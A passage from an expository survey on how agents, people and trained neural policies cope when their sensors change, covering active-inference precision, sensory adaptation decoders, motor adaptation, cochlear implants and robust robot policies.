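The agent can also use the tones to infer whether it is focused or distracted. In this model, an odd-sounding tone has a probability of about 0.12 if the agent is focused and 0.34 if it is distracted, so hearing one favours distraction by nearly 3 to 1. An ordinary tone favours focus, but only by about 1.3 to 1.

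In the simulations, Sandved-Smith and colleagues produced the cycle they were looking for, in which the agent loses focus, notices, and redirects its attention. When they switched meta-awareness from high to low by hand, the agent was distracted more often and took longer to return to the task. According to Whyte and colleagues, who review the model, an agent with low meta-awareness only noticed its distraction when oddballs occurred. A possible reason is that, with the invented numbers, an unexpected tone is much stronger evidence about attention than an expected one.

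These results show that the mechanism can produce something like mind-wandering, but not that people's minds wander for this reason. Sandved-Smith and colleagues built in links between distraction and low precision, and between low meta-awareness and poor knowledge of one's own attention, so the slower recovery follows fairly directly from their assumptions. They leave fitting the model to behavioural and neural data for future work.

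This is state augmentation, with "focused" and "distracted" as the sensor's conditions. Adding meta-awareness repeats the step one level up. Bellingrath notes that the agent cannot inspect its highest-level inference in this way without another level above it. Since the number of levels is finite, the agent has to take the precision at the top level for granted.

### When is it right to change precision?

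Bellingrath says that higher precision brings "faster and more reliable inferences". Higher precision does make inferences faster, but whether it makes them more reliable depends on what has happened to the sensor.

Paying attention might improve the agent's hearing, perhaps because it turns its head or stops making noise. If its accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.97, an exponent of 2 gives the correct observation model, and the agent should assign "left" a probability of 0.97 after one report. If its accuracy stays at 0.85, the exponent only makes the agent overconfident. After one report, it will open the other door expecting to gain 6.7 points, but it will lose 6.5 on average.

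Too little precision does less damage here. An agent with a true accuracy of 0.85 and an exponent of 0.5 needs a lead of four reports to reach the confidence that a lead of two justifies. It listens an average of 5.7 times per round when 2.7 would be enough, but it hardly ever opens the wrong door.

Expected free energy does not protect the agent from overconfidence, because the agent calculates it from its own model. With an exponent of 1, the agent expects to gain 0.27 nats of information about the tiger by listening once. With an exponent of 2, it expects 0.56. The agent therefore expects a mental action that raises the exponent to let it learn about twice as much, even if its hearing has not improved. A reward-maximising planner with the same false model would make a similar mistake. The problem is that the agent can choose its precision without checking it against anything.

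*Awareness of being*, a later model of mindfulness and mind-wandering, criticises earlier models for setting sensory precision directly and arbitrarily. It instead adjusts precision by minimising free energy, which is an improvement because it ties precision to the agent's data. But an agent that judges its precision by how well reports agree with its own conclusions can reason in a circle, like the agent that counted its guesses. If it assumes an accuracy of 0.97, it will conclude that about 97% of its reports were correct.

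The agent can avoid this circularity by listening twice in each round and comparing how often the two reports agree when it is focused and when it is distracted. Alternatively, it could keep separate counts for the two attentional states and open some doors to check what it heard. Either way, the exponent becomes an estimate of how much difference the agent's concentration actually makes.

### Changing the structure of the model

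Counts and exponents change the numbers in $A$ but not its size. *Structure learning* covers larger changes, such as changes to which observations depend on which states, or to the number of states.

Friston and colleagues return to the three balls with an agent that doesn't know the rule. It already knows how the game works, including how colours look and what its movements do, and lacks only the part of $A$ that links the balls and its answer to "correct" or "incorrect". The modeller supplies a set of candidate rules, each a possible version of that part. The agent starts with counts averaged over all the candidates and adds to them as it plays. *Bayesian model reduction* then lets it calculate from the accumulated counts how well each candidate explains the evidence, without replaying the whole history.

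Expected free energy here includes another term for information about which candidate rule is right, so the agent prefers experiments that distinguish between the remaining rules. This term covers only the next action, because looking further ahead would require simulating how the counts will change at every step. Once the log odds in favour of one rule reach 16 (odds of about 9 million to 1), the agent adopts that rule and drops the others.

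The paper suggests multiplying the winner's counts by a large number such as 512 to stop the agent from exploring further. This is efficient if the rule is permanent, but would make the agent very slow to adapt if the rule later changed. As an alternative, the paper mentions keeping the counts small, which leaves the agent "impressionable".

All of this selects from a list, and Friston and colleagues describe the elaboration of alternative models as an outstanding issue. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) shrinks the model but does not enlarge it. After 600 steps of learning, its procedure removes the hidden states that the evidence suggests the agent can do without. It deletes their columns from $A$, their rows and columns from the transition table, and the matching counts. The agent then continues for another 400 interactions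 with the smaller model. An earlier application of the method reset such states but kept their places in the tables.

Deleting a state is risky if the sensor may change. If an agent's ear has worn down to an accuracy of 0.5, "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right" have identical columns in its observation model. A procedure that scored the model only on how well it explained the ear's reports would give no reason to keep both states. If somebody then repaired the ear, its reports would again carry information about which side the tiger was on, but the agent's model would no longer distinguish the two sides.

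Growth is harder, because the agent has to notice that something is missing. In the task of *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, an agent sees one of eight animals, each with its own combination of visual features, and names it, or says only "bird" or "fish" if it isn't sure. A ninth animal with familiar features would need a new column in $A$. A modeller can include a few spare columns for this, with flat counts, which the agent fills in when no existing state explains what it sees. A feature the agent had never seen would need a new row, and the modeller could reserve one for "anything else". This would keep the belief update from failing on an observation with zero probability, but the agent could not tell unfamiliar features apart, because they would all share that row.

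## Human perception after adaptation, distortion and injury

In active inference simulations, a modeller specifies the rules by which agents change their observation models. Researchers have to infer the brain's rules from the mistakes people make when their senses change. A person who watches a waterfall for a minute and then looks at the rocks beside it sees the rocks drift upwards. A person who puts on prism glasses that shift everything to the right reaches too far to the right, but only for the first few attempts. After the waterfall, the brain seems to misinterpret signals from its own neurons until the effect wears off, whereas it soon corrects the error caused by the prisms.

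### Encoding and decoding

Neuroscientists often divide perception into two stages. An *encoder* turns a stimulus into activity in a population of sensory neurons, and a *decoder* turns that activity into a percept. The encoder corresponds to the observation function, and the decoder relies on an observation model. Both are part of the same person, but either can change without the other.

Take three neurons that respond most strongly to motion at 0°, 20° and 40°. An object moving at 20° makes them fire 10, 20 and 10 times. A simple decoder averages the three preferred directions, weighting each one by its neuron's spikes:

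$$\frac{10 \times 0 + 20 \times 20 + 10 \times 40}{10+20+10} = 20$$

Now suppose the person watches motion at 0° for a while. Neurons respond less after prolonged stimulation, and responses fall most in those that prefer the stimulus (the *adapter*). If the first neuron's responses fall by half and the second's by a quarter, the same object produces 5, 15 and 10 spikes, and the average is 23.3°. The object seems to move in a direction further from the adapter than its true direction. A decoder with information about each neuron's adaptation could avoid this error by dividing each count by that neuron's remaining responsiveness, which would restore the counts to 10, 20 and 10 and the average to 20°.

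*Is the Homunculus “Aware” of Sensory Adaptation?* (Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli, 2009) examines whether the brain makes this correction by comparing two kinds of decoder. An *aware* decoder adjusts its calculation to the adapted neurons, while an *unaware* decoder keeps the calculation that was best before adaptation. "Aware" means only that the decoder's observation model is up to date, and doesn't imply consciousness.

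### What the two decoders predict

Researchers measure the effects of adaptation in two ways. *Bias* is the average difference between what a person perceives and the true stimulus. The *discrimination threshold* is the smallest difference between two stimuli that the person can reliably detect. If $\sigma(s)$ is the standard deviation of the person's estimates of a stimulus $s$, and $b'(s)$ is the rate at which the bias changes as the stimulus changes, the threshold is

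$$\delta(s) = D\,\frac{\sigma(s)}{1 + b'(s)}$$

where $D$ depends on how often the person has to be right. Suppose adaptation has stretched perception near the adapter, so that two directions 4° apart now seem 5° apart. Then $b' = 0.25$, and if the estimates are no more scattered than before, the threshold falls by a fifth.

But stretching the scale can't create information. Seriès and colleagues prove that the threshold is at least $D/\sqrt{I(s)}$, where $I(s)$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely the neurons' responses specify the stimulus. The bias cancels out of this limit, so the limit applies to both aware and unaware decoders.

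They then simulated 100 neurons that respond to motion. Adaptation lowered the neurons' responsiveness by up to 85%, most strongly in neurons that prefer the adapter. Both decoders chose the direction that made the neurons' responses most probable. The aware decoder calculated those probabilities for the adapted neurons, and the unaware decoder used the probabilities from before adaptation.

In experiments, people see directions within about 90° of the adapter as farther from it than they are. Their discrimination thresholds stay the same or improve slightly near the adapter, but get much worse farther away. The aware decoder reproduced the changes in threshold fairly well but had no bias. The unaware decoder produced a large bias in the right direction, and its thresholds also rose for directions away from the adapter.

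Adaptation to contrast gave a similar result. After looking at a high-contrast pattern, people see every pattern as fainter than it is. They also become worse at telling low contrasts apart and slightly better at telling high contrasts apart. In a simulation of 60 neurons, both decoders reproduced the changes in discrimination, but only the unaware one reproduced the fainter appearance. The case for an unaware decoder therefore rests mainly on the biases rather than on discrimination.

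The unaware decoder doesn't reproduce the small improvement in discrimination that some experiments find at the adapter, or the slight reversal of the bias for directions very far from it. Seriès and colleagues can account for these by adding other changes in the neurons. For example, if neurons near the adapter become more selective, discrimination there improves. But the results depend heavily on which changes are added. If the neurons' preferred directions shift away from the adapter, the unaware decoder's bias reverses and percepts move *towards* it. In addition, most of the evidence about neurons comes from cats and monkeys, while most of the evidence about perception comes from people.

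*An Adaptation-Induced Repulsion Illusion in Tactile Spatial Perception* offers the same explanation for an illusion of touch. Prolonged vibration at one spot on the arm makes nearby neurons less responsive, and later touches seem further from that spot than they are. In the proposed model, the brain interprets the neurons' activity without allowing for this change.

Adaptation may instead change people's judgements without changing their perception. *Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?* raises this question for more complex properties. A change in sensitivity near the adapted value is reasonable evidence that the encoder has changed, because merely becoming more inclined to give a certain answer would not make a person better or worse at detecting differences. Simple aftereffects, such as those for motion and contrast, often show this change in sensitivity.

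### An aware decoder that is still biased

An aware decoder can also produce repulsion if adaptation changes the neurons in a different way. In *Sensory Adaptation within a Bayesian Framework for Perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli start from an observer who combines a prior with the likelihood of a sensory measurement. They conclude that adaptation must change the likelihood rather than the prior. Someone who has just seen a lot of motion in one direction might reasonably expect more of it, but a higher prior near that direction would pull percepts towards it, and people's percepts move away. For the prior to cause repulsion, the observer would have to consider a direction less likely because it had just appeared repeatedly, which Stocker and Simoncelli find inconsistent with the idea of a prior.

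They suggest that the brain moves some of its limited resources to the values it has been seeing. Measurements near the adapter then become more reliable and measurements further away become less so. To see why this causes repulsion, suppose the adapter is at 0° and the observer gets a measurement of 20°. Compare two candidates for the true direction, 10° and 30°. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10° everywhere, they are equally likely. Now let adaptation reduce the standard deviation to 6° at a true direction of 10° and raise it to 12° at 30°. The likelihoods become

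$$\frac{1}{6}\,e^{-10^2/(2\times 6^2)} \approx 0.042 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{12}\,e^{-10^2/(2\times 12^2)} \approx 0.059$$

The direction further from the adapter is now 1.4 times as likely, because if the object had been moving at 10°, the more reliable measurement would probably have been closer to 10°. The observer has the right noise model and reasons correctly, but on average still perceives directions as further from the adapter than they are.

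With a flat prior, this model reproduced the general shape of people's biases and thresholds for motion. It also predicted a small repulsion 180° from the adapter, which appears in one set of measurements. Seriès and colleagues, two of whom had built this model, acknowledge that it produces repulsion without an unaware decoder. The two models differ in their neurons as well as their decoders. In the unaware model, neurons near the adapter become less responsive and their signal-to-noise ratio falls, whereas in the Bayesian model signals near the adapter become more reliable.

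Recordings from animals give some support to the second assumption. In *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1*, researchers showed mice one striped pattern more often than others. Neurons in the visual cortex responded less to patterns similar to the frequent one, but a decoder fitted to the recordings became better at telling those patterns apart. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* likewise found that a decoder optimised for the adapted state discriminated whisker vibrations better than an equivalent decoder did without adaptation. So a drop in activity need not mean a loss of information. These experiments show what an aware decoder could extract from the neurons, but not that the animal's brain has such a decoder.

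Other recordings suggest that the unaware decoder is an incomplete explanation. *Attractive serial dependence overcomes repulsive neuronal adaptation* compared people's reports of a pattern's orientation with the orientation decoded from their brain scans. Activity in the visual cortex was biased away from the previous pattern, as adaptation predicts, but people's reports were biased towards it. An unaware decoder alone would pass the first bias on to the reports, so some later stage must outweigh it. A prior in favour of recent stimuli could do this. Stocker and Simoncelli allowed for such a prior when they suggested that changes in the likelihood might hide changes in the prior.

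*Decoding contextual influences on auditory perception from primary auditory cortex* found a similar puzzle in hearing, using recordings from seven ferrets and 16 people. The experiment used tones whose pitches form a circle, so a step of half an octave can sound like a rise or a fall. If other tones come first, people tend to hear the step in the direction that passes through the pitches of those tones. But adaptation pushed the neural representations of the two test tones away from the earlier tones, which made that route round the circle longer. A listener who heard the step as following the shorter route would have reported the opposite direction. A bias in where neurons represent a tone therefore doesn't always predict what people will perceive.

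### Correcting a missed reach

A missed reach gives a person a sign that their perception has gone wrong, unlike the waterfall or a high-contrast pattern. *The statistical determinants of adaptation rate in human reaching* (Burge, Ernst and Banks, 2008) describes an experiment that Hermann von Helmholtz published in 1867. He had people reach for a visible target too quickly to correct the movement on the way, then placed a prism in front of their eyes that shifted the target's apparent position to the right. They missed to the right at first, but after a few attempts they were reaching to the true position. When the prism comes off after such practice, people miss to the left for a while because they have changed how they convert what they see into a movement.

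Motor adaptation can change perception as well as movement. *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* compared a group that learned from sensory errors with a group that learned from reward. Afterwards, the first group felt their hand to be 8.8° to the left of where it was, while the second group's sense of hand position hadn't changed significantly. People can evidently learn to act differently without recalibrating their senses, so better reaching doesn't prove that their observation model has changed.

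How much of an error should a person correct after one miss? A consistent error calls for a full correction, while a random slip calls for none, and a single miss could be either. Burge and colleagues compared people with a Kalman filter, which corrects a fixed fraction $K$ of each error. If the right conversion from sight to movement drifts with a standard deviation of $\sigma_x$ between reaches, and the person can measure each error with a standard deviation of $\sigma_z$, the filter's fraction settles at

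$$K = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_z^2}$$

This predicts that people will adapt more slowly when it is hard to see where their reach ended, and faster when the conversion has been changing a lot.

In each reaching experiment, 24 people moved a stylus across a tablet they couldn't see, aiming for a target on a screen. After each reach, a blurred blob appeared for half a second to show where they had landed. After 60 reaches, the experimenters shifted the blob by 8.2° up and to the right, or about 2 cm on the tablet. They kept the shift for 50 reaches and then removed it for the last 50.

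The experiment tested the first prediction by varying the blur. People could reliably see differences in position as small as 0.4° with the sharpest blob, but only 2.4° with the most blurred. They adapted more slowly when the blob was more blurred. The best-fitting filter had a drift of 0.08° per reach. With that value, the formula gives a correction of about 25% per reach for the sharpest blob, which would remove half the error in two or three reaches, and under 5% for the most blurred, which would take about 15 reaches. The fit explained 61% of the variation in average adaptation rates across conditions.

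Burge and colleagues also stretched the blob so that it was sharp in one direction and blurred in the other. People then corrected the error faster in the sharp direction, and their reaches approached the target along a curve. A person who trusted all blurred feedback less would have corrected the error equally slowly in both directions.

To test the second prediction, the experimenters made the relation between the stylus and the blob drift at random from one reach to the next, with each change adding to the last. When the blob was blurred, people adapted faster if the relation drifted more. The experimenters saw no difference with a sharp blob, but they hadn't expected one. They calculated that people would remove 97% of the error in two reaches, too few to measure a change in speed.

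The filter failed to predict how people adapted to a different kind of variation. When the experimenters moved the blob by a random amount after each reach, without letting the changes build up, the filter's correction should have become smaller, but people adapted at the same speed as before. Burge and colleagues think people may be slower to learn about this kind of random error than about blur, because they can see blur in a single blob but have to compare many reaches to detect scatter. Relying on a long record of past errors may also be unwise if conditions outside the laboratory often change.

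The findings on adaptation speed aren't entirely consistent. Cheng and Sabes (2007), in *Calibration of visually guided reaching is driven by error-corrective learning*, tested ten people and concluded that how they adapted did not depend on the sequence of shifts they experienced. This seems to conflict with the finding that people adapt faster after a history of wandering shifts, unless the sequences in the 2007 study did not differ in ways that affect the filter.

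Adaptation also depends on the kind of distortion. A prism or a shifted blob moves everything by the same amount, so one correction works everywhere. Progressive lenses, which many older people wear to see both near and far, have a magnification that varies with height in the visual field. Burge and colleagues report that new wearers often have mild vertigo for one to two weeks, and suggest that they adapt slowly because the change is more complex than those the brain normally encounters.

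### Was it my arm or the stone?

A person who misses also has to work out what caused the error. *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (Berniker and Kording, 2008) gives the example of someone who throws a stone that lands short. The stone may be heavier than they thought, or their arm may be weaker. Either explanation calls for more effort on the next throw, but how much effort they should use with another stone or with the other arm depends on which explanation is right.

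Suppose the throw lands 10 cm short and there is no measurement noise, so the two causes must add up to exactly 10 cm. Before the throw, the person expects no error from either cause, with a variance of 1 for the body and 4 for the world (in square centimetres). As with a Kalman filter that estimates a sensor's bias, the more uncertain cause takes the larger share of the error:

$$\text{body} = \frac{1}{1+4} \times 10 = 2\ \text{cm}, \qquad \text{world} = \frac{4}{1+4} \times 10 = 8\ \text{cm}$$

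The person is still unsure how much of the error came from their arm and how much came from the world. Throwing the same stone with the same arm again wouldn't help. They would learn more by switching arms, because only the error that came from the world would carry over.

In this example, the person would carry an 8 cm correction over to the other arm. If the stone caused the whole error, the first throw with that arm would still fall 2 cm short. If the first arm caused the whole error, the throw would go 8 cm too far. When using the first arm without the stone, the person would keep only a 2 cm correction.

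Berniker and Kording built this idea into a simulation of a two-joint arm, using a version of the Kalman filter to estimate 13 properties of the arm and its surroundings. An adjustable number, $\alpha$, sets how variable the world is relative to the body, as a ratio of standard deviations. They chose $\alpha = 0.4$ as the best fit, which makes the body more variable than the world. If the two causes were otherwise equal, the simulation would attribute about 8.6 cm of a 10 cm error to the body and 1.4 cm to the world, almost the reverse of the example above.

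Simulations of other researchers' published experiments tested the model. In one experiment, people learned to reach accurately in a rotating room, which pushes a moving arm sideways. When the room stopped and they switched arms, their reaches were straight but slightly off target. According to the model, they had learned a small correction for a disturbance in the world and carried it over to the other arm after the disturbance had gone. The model's average error was 3.8 mm, compared with 10.0 mm when it attributed all movement errors to the world and 16.7 mm when it attributed them all to the body.

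Another experiment used a robot handle that pushed people's hands as they moved. After they had adapted and let go of the handle, their reaches were still off, though by less than when they held it. The model predicts this if people attribute some of the error to their own arm. The model was less able to distinguish between explanations when the researchers attached a weight to the arm. Its error was 16.5 mm, only slightly better than the 17.3 mm from assuming that people attribute errors only to the world.

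These fits are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be, because Berniker and Kording chose $\alpha$ using the same experiments. They also had to simulate a room that rotated five times as fast as the real one and a weight five times as heavy. To explain why people often transfer learning from their dominant arm to the other but not the reverse, they gave the non-dominant arm an even lower $\alpha$ of 0.1. People could plausibly be less certain about an arm they use less, but Berniker and Kording chose this value to fit the data too.

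People should blame their bodies more for a disturbance that grows gradually, because muscles tire slowly, while a sudden disturbance probably comes from outside. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings* describes experiments that agree with this. After people adapted to a force that grew gradually, their first errors with the other arm were about twice as large as after a sudden force, which suggests that they had carried over less of the correction. In another study, people also made larger errors after letting go of the robot handle if the force had grown gradually. *It's too quick to blame myself* (Fercho and Baugh, 2014) examined the same question in object lifting, where researchers had rarely studied the speed of a change.

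Even when people can plainly see that an error comes from outside, they evidently can't fully control which part of their model changes. In *External error attribution dampens efferent-based predictions but not proprioceptive changes*, Gastrock, Modchalingam and colleagues (2020) had people learn to reach while a screen showed their movements rotated. They made the cause obvious to some participants by demonstrating the rotation on every trial, and to others by letting them see their own hand. If people could assign the whole error to the display, they should have gone back to normal as soon as the rotation ended. Their unintended errors after training were smaller than usual but didn't disappear, and the changes in where they felt their hand to be did not shrink in the same way.

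People adapt much less to their own random slips than to errors imposed from outside. *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning* separated errors that experimenters imposed from those caused by variability in people's own movements. Across 16 participants, sensitivity averaged 0.60 to imposed errors and 0.02 to self-made errors, the latter indistinguishable from zero. This is compatible with Berniker and Kording's conclusion that people mostly blame their bodies, because a slip in one movement, unlike a lasting change in the arm, won't happen again and so needs no correction. The paper's model combines vision, the felt position of the hand and other cues to estimate the probability that an outside disturbance is present, and adapts in proportion to that probability.

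Some findings on transfer may not depend on whether people attribute errors to their arms or to the outside world. *Enhanced crosslimb transfer of force-field learning* found that people transferred more learning between arms when the forces were the same for both, whether described by direction in space or by joint movement. A model in which the brain uses both descriptions would explain this directly. The attribution account is harder to test here because it could predict either more or less transfer, depending on how certain people are about their arms in the vertical direction and whether they associate vertical forces with the outside world.

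Experience with a particular body part may also matter. In *Generalization of Motor Learning Depends on the History of Prior Action*, people who learned to correct a rotated cursor with their arm learned faster with their wrist afterwards, but training the wrist first didn't help the arm. Training the arm also didn't help the wrist if people had already practised with the wrist. The paper attributes this to how people learn to associate a disturbance with the situation in which it occurs. A fixed division between body and world would not predict that earlier practice could block the transfer.

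### Hearing through a cochlear implant

A cochlear implant makes a much larger change than a pair of prisms, because it replaces part of the encoder. In a healthy ear, hair cells along the cochlea turn sound into nerve signals. Cells near the entrance respond to high frequencies and cells near the far end to low ones. With an implant, an external processor divides sound into frequency bands and sends each band to one of a dozen or two electrodes inside the cochlea, which stimulate the auditory nerve, bypassing damaged hair cells. The electrodes often don't reach the far end, so low sounds may stimulate nerve fibres that used to carry higher ones.

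Adults who could hear before they became deaf often find that voices sound squeaky or mechanical when a cochlear implant is first switched on, as one would expect if their decoder still interprets each fibre's activity as it did before. If sounds at 500 hertz now stimulate fibres that used to respond to 1,000 hertz, they will seem an octave too high. With practice, voices usually come to sound more natural, and most users understand speech much better. They tend to improve fastest in the first few months and more slowly over the rest of the first year, although results vary widely. Users can often check what they heard by lip-reading or by working out what would make sense in the conversation, much as someone wearing prisms can check their aim by seeing that they missed a target.

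Children who are born deaf tend to do much better with spoken language if they receive an implant in their first few years. Starting later is a disadvantage even though these children have no earlier interpretation of sound to unlearn.

Even experienced implant users usually have trouble with melodies and with following one voice in a noisy room. A few electrodes cannot reproduce the detail that thousands of hair cells provided, and current from each electrode spreads to nerve fibres near neighbouring electrodes. A listener can learn to hear 500 hertz when the implant stimulates fibres that used to respond to 1,000 hertz. But if notes at 500 and 520 hertz produce the same pattern of nerve activity, practice will not help the listener tell them apart.

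## Trained neural policies when their inputs change

People with a cochlear implant keep learning for months after they first hear through it. A robot controlled by a neural network usually can't do the same, because engineers normally freeze the network's weights when training ends. If someone then knocks the robot's camera out of position, the network processes the new images exactly as it processed the old ones.

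### An observation model hidden in the weights

A *neural policy* is a network that takes observations as input and outputs actions. Training adjusts all its weights together to earn more reward or to imitate recorded behaviour, so the same weights encode both what the inputs mean and what to do about them. Unlike a Kalman filter, a neural policy has no separate observation model that an engineer can edit.

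A policy with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart with force

$$u = 10\,\theta + 3\,\omega$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's tilt to the right and $\omega$ is the rate at which the tilt is changing. If the tilt is 0.1 and the pole is already swinging back at a rate of 0.2, the force is $10 \times 0.1 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. Now swap the two input wires. The force becomes $10 \times (-0.2) + 3 \times 0.1 = -1.7$, a hard push in the wrong direction. If the speed sensor instead dies and sends only zeros, the force is 1.0, which is too strong, because zero is also a normal reading for a pole that isn't swinging. The pole, the cart and the goal are the same in all three cases. With two weights, an engineer could undo the swap by hand. A real policy may have millions, and no single one of them means "the second input is a speed".

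A *learned world model* is a little more modular. An encoder network compresses each observation into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and another network predicts how the representation will change after each action. A planner or policy uses these predictions to choose an action. Most of the observation model is in the encoder, but the encoder still consists of weights that nobody can read directly.

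Moving the camera causes more trouble than changing the lighting. *WARP-VLA* (2026) discusses this for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Moving the camera changes both how objects look and which movement reaches a given point in the image. If a camera turns by 10 degrees, an object half a metre away appears about 9 centimetres to one side of its true position. The policy may still recognise the object but miss it when closing the gripper.

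### Policies that ignore the change

One remedy is to prepare the policy in advance to behave the same way whichever version of the sensor it has. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) designed the network so that its behavior does not depend on the order of its inputs.

Their network gives each input channel its own small module, called a sensory neuron. All the modules have the same weights. Module $i$ receives only its own channel, $o_t[i]$, and the agent's previous action, $a_{t-1}$, from which it computes a *key* $f_k(o_t[i], a_{t-1})$ and a *value* $f_v(o_t[i])$. The keys form the rows of a matrix $K$ and the values form the rows of a matrix $V$. An attention mechanism combines them into a single code:

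$$m_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(QW_q)(KW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)(VW_v)$$

Here $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are weight matrices, $d_q$ is a scaling constant, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $Q$ is a fixed table of numbers. The first factor uses the keys to set how much each channel contributes to each part of the code, and the second supplies the contributions. The rest of the policy receives only $m_t$.

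The code adds up one contribution per channel, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Because $Q$ is fixed, swapping two inputs only swaps the corresponding rows in $K$ and $V$, so $m_t$ stays the same. In ordinary self-attention, $Q$ also depends on the inputs, so reordering them would reorder the outputs. The sum can also have any number of terms, so the agent can accept extra channels without retraining.

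A module's input channel isn't fixed in advance, so the module has to identify it from the signal. In the simpler tasks the key comes from an LSTM, a network with memory, which can recognise a signal by how it changes over time. That may not be enough for a legged robot, which has many joint angles with the same range and similar movements. Each module therefore also receives the previous action, so that it can detect which signals respond to which commands.

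Tang and Ha tested the design on a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. There are five inputs: the cart's position and speed, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular speed. These are average scores over 1,000 episodes:

| Network | Five inputs | Five inputs, shuffled | Each input twice | Five inputs and five noise channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
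| Plain, trained with five inputs | 593 | 38 | – | – |
| Plain, trained with ten inputs | – | – | 593 | 137 |
| Permutation-invariant, trained with five inputs | 472 | 471 | 471 | 461 |

Scores varied greatly between episodes, with standard deviations above 400 for the permutation-invariant network. Its near-identical scores with ordered and shuffled inputs follow from the equation. An untrained network of this design would also score the same in both conditions, though poorly. The result confirms that the design works, but it isn't evidence that the agent learned to detect a shuffle.

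The noise test is more informative about learning, because nothing in the equation removes a useless channel. But the test was mild, since the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and a channel's contribution in this version of the network cannot exceed its reading. The plain network also had a harder task, because it had trained with ten real signals and lost half of them.

Even when nothing goes wrong, the design scored lower than the plain network, 472 against 593. Tang and Ha attribute the gap to the time each module needs at the start of every episode to identify its signal. After a mid-episode shuffle, the modules have to identify their signals again, because each one's memory comes from a channel it no longer receives. The exact guarantee doesn't cover that period, although Tang and Ha report that the agent can still do its task after several shuffles in one episode.

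They also trained agents for a simulated four-legged robot with 28 inputs and for two video games, CarRacing and Pong. For the games, they cut the screen into 6-by-6-pixel patches, 256 in one game and 196 in the other, and shuffled them. Agents trained with a small fraction of the patches did better when they received more. Later work such as *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) changes the attention mechanism to try to make these networks train faster.

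The guarantee covers changes in the order of the channels, but not changes in what their values mean. If a tilt sensor started reporting degrees instead of radians, or its sign were reversed, the code $m_t$ would change, and any recovery would depend on what the modules had learned.

No equally neat design exists for a moved camera, which hides some surfaces and reveals others. Researchers mostly train policies to handle it instead. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) divides these methods into those that give the policy images from more viewpoints and those that train the encoder to produce similar representations from every viewpoint. Its own method requires only a compact description of the action to stay the same across viewpoints, not the representation of the whole scene.

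*ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy network to also estimate where the gripper and the relevant objects are relative to the camera. After training, the network needs only colour images. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 37.4% to 78.4% when the external camera was in a position the policy had not seen. The gains were smaller when the objects, the scene or the camera's internal settings changed. On four tasks with real robots, the policy succeeded 68.1% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the strongest alternative and 3.1% for a policy that simply imitated demonstrations from one viewpoint.

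Tu and colleagues also found that several existing policies had learned a shortcut, relying heavily on the robot's readings of its own joints. Their performance dropped sharply when the researchers masked those readings. Retraining on images alone recovered much of the loss, so the images had contained most of the necessary information. Designers may therefore misjudge which sensor a policy depends on and protect the wrong one.

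The policy had not seen the test viewpoints before, but its training had prepared it for changes in viewpoint. These results are therefore good evidence about moved cameras but little evidence about other changes, such as a cracked lens.

### Memory that identifies the sensor's condition

A policy with memory can instead adjust to the sensor during an episode, without any change to its weights. Suppose the designers change the sensor's condition in every training episode, for example by adding a new random offset. The policy with the highest average reward is then the best policy for an enlarged POMDP whose hidden state includes the sensor mode. To match that policy, the network has to remember any information about the sensor from its recent inputs that matters for its actions. Training thus pushes the memory towards approximate inference over sensor modes. The range of training conditions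 serves as the prior, much as in Bayes-adaptive planning, except that nobody specifies the prior explicitly.

This prior also limits what the network can infer. Suppose an agent at the two doors had a hearing accuracy of 0.85 in half of its training episodes and 0.6 in the other half. A perfectly trained network would act like the earlier agent that keeps track of whether its ear is good or worn. Suppose someone then swaps its left and right microphones, which never happened in training. The tiger is on the left, but the agent mostly hears "right". After four reports of "right" in a row, the network would act as if the tiger were on the right with a probability of 0.96. It would also act as if its ear were probably good, because consistent reports in training came more often from a good ear than a worn one.

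*Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (Omi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested how far this kind of memory carries over to new disturbances. The policies applied torque to keep a simulated pendulum upright, using readings of the two coordinates of its tip and its angular speed. In one version of the task, all three readings were disturbed by a sine wave whose amplitude and period varied randomly from episode to episode. The amplitude was between 0.5 and 2, so the disturbance could exceed the position readings themselves, which normally range from −1 to 1.

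Policies did better in this task when their memory received past torques as well as past readings. If a known torque should have moved the tip by 0.1 and the reading changed by 0.4, the other 0.3 probably came from the disturbance. Tang and Ha's modules receive actions for a similar reason.

Omi and colleagues took networks trained on random sine waves and tested them on other disturbances without retraining. The networks performed well with two waves added together, waves that died away, and a constant offset, but badly with random noise. Omi and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit the pattern in a disturbance, which noise doesn't have.

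The networks generalised, but only to disturbances similar to those they had trained on. Over a short period, a constant offset looks much like a very slow wave. Noise requires a different response, because the policy has to average it out instead of following it. The networks seem to have learned to track smooth disturbances, which is useful but much narrower than recognising any unfamiliar change in a sensor.

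The paper also tests a simulated rover with slipping wheels. Slip changes how the rover moves but doesn't affect its sensors, so this tests changed transitions, though the pattern is similar. On irregular slip, the best policy trained on wave-like slip scored −1.70, while one trained on irregular slip scored −1.36 and one trained without slip scored −5.20. When the researchers doubled the size of the random changes in the slip, the first policy's score fell to −5.95.

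*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) presents CaDiff, a method that removes noise from observations using a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise in small steps. Such a model normally learns by adding noise to clean data and then removing it. Li and colleagues assume that the incoming data already contain $\delta$ steps' worth of noise, so CaDiff removes more noise than it adds. It then learns to treat observations alike if they lead to the same rewards and the same next states.

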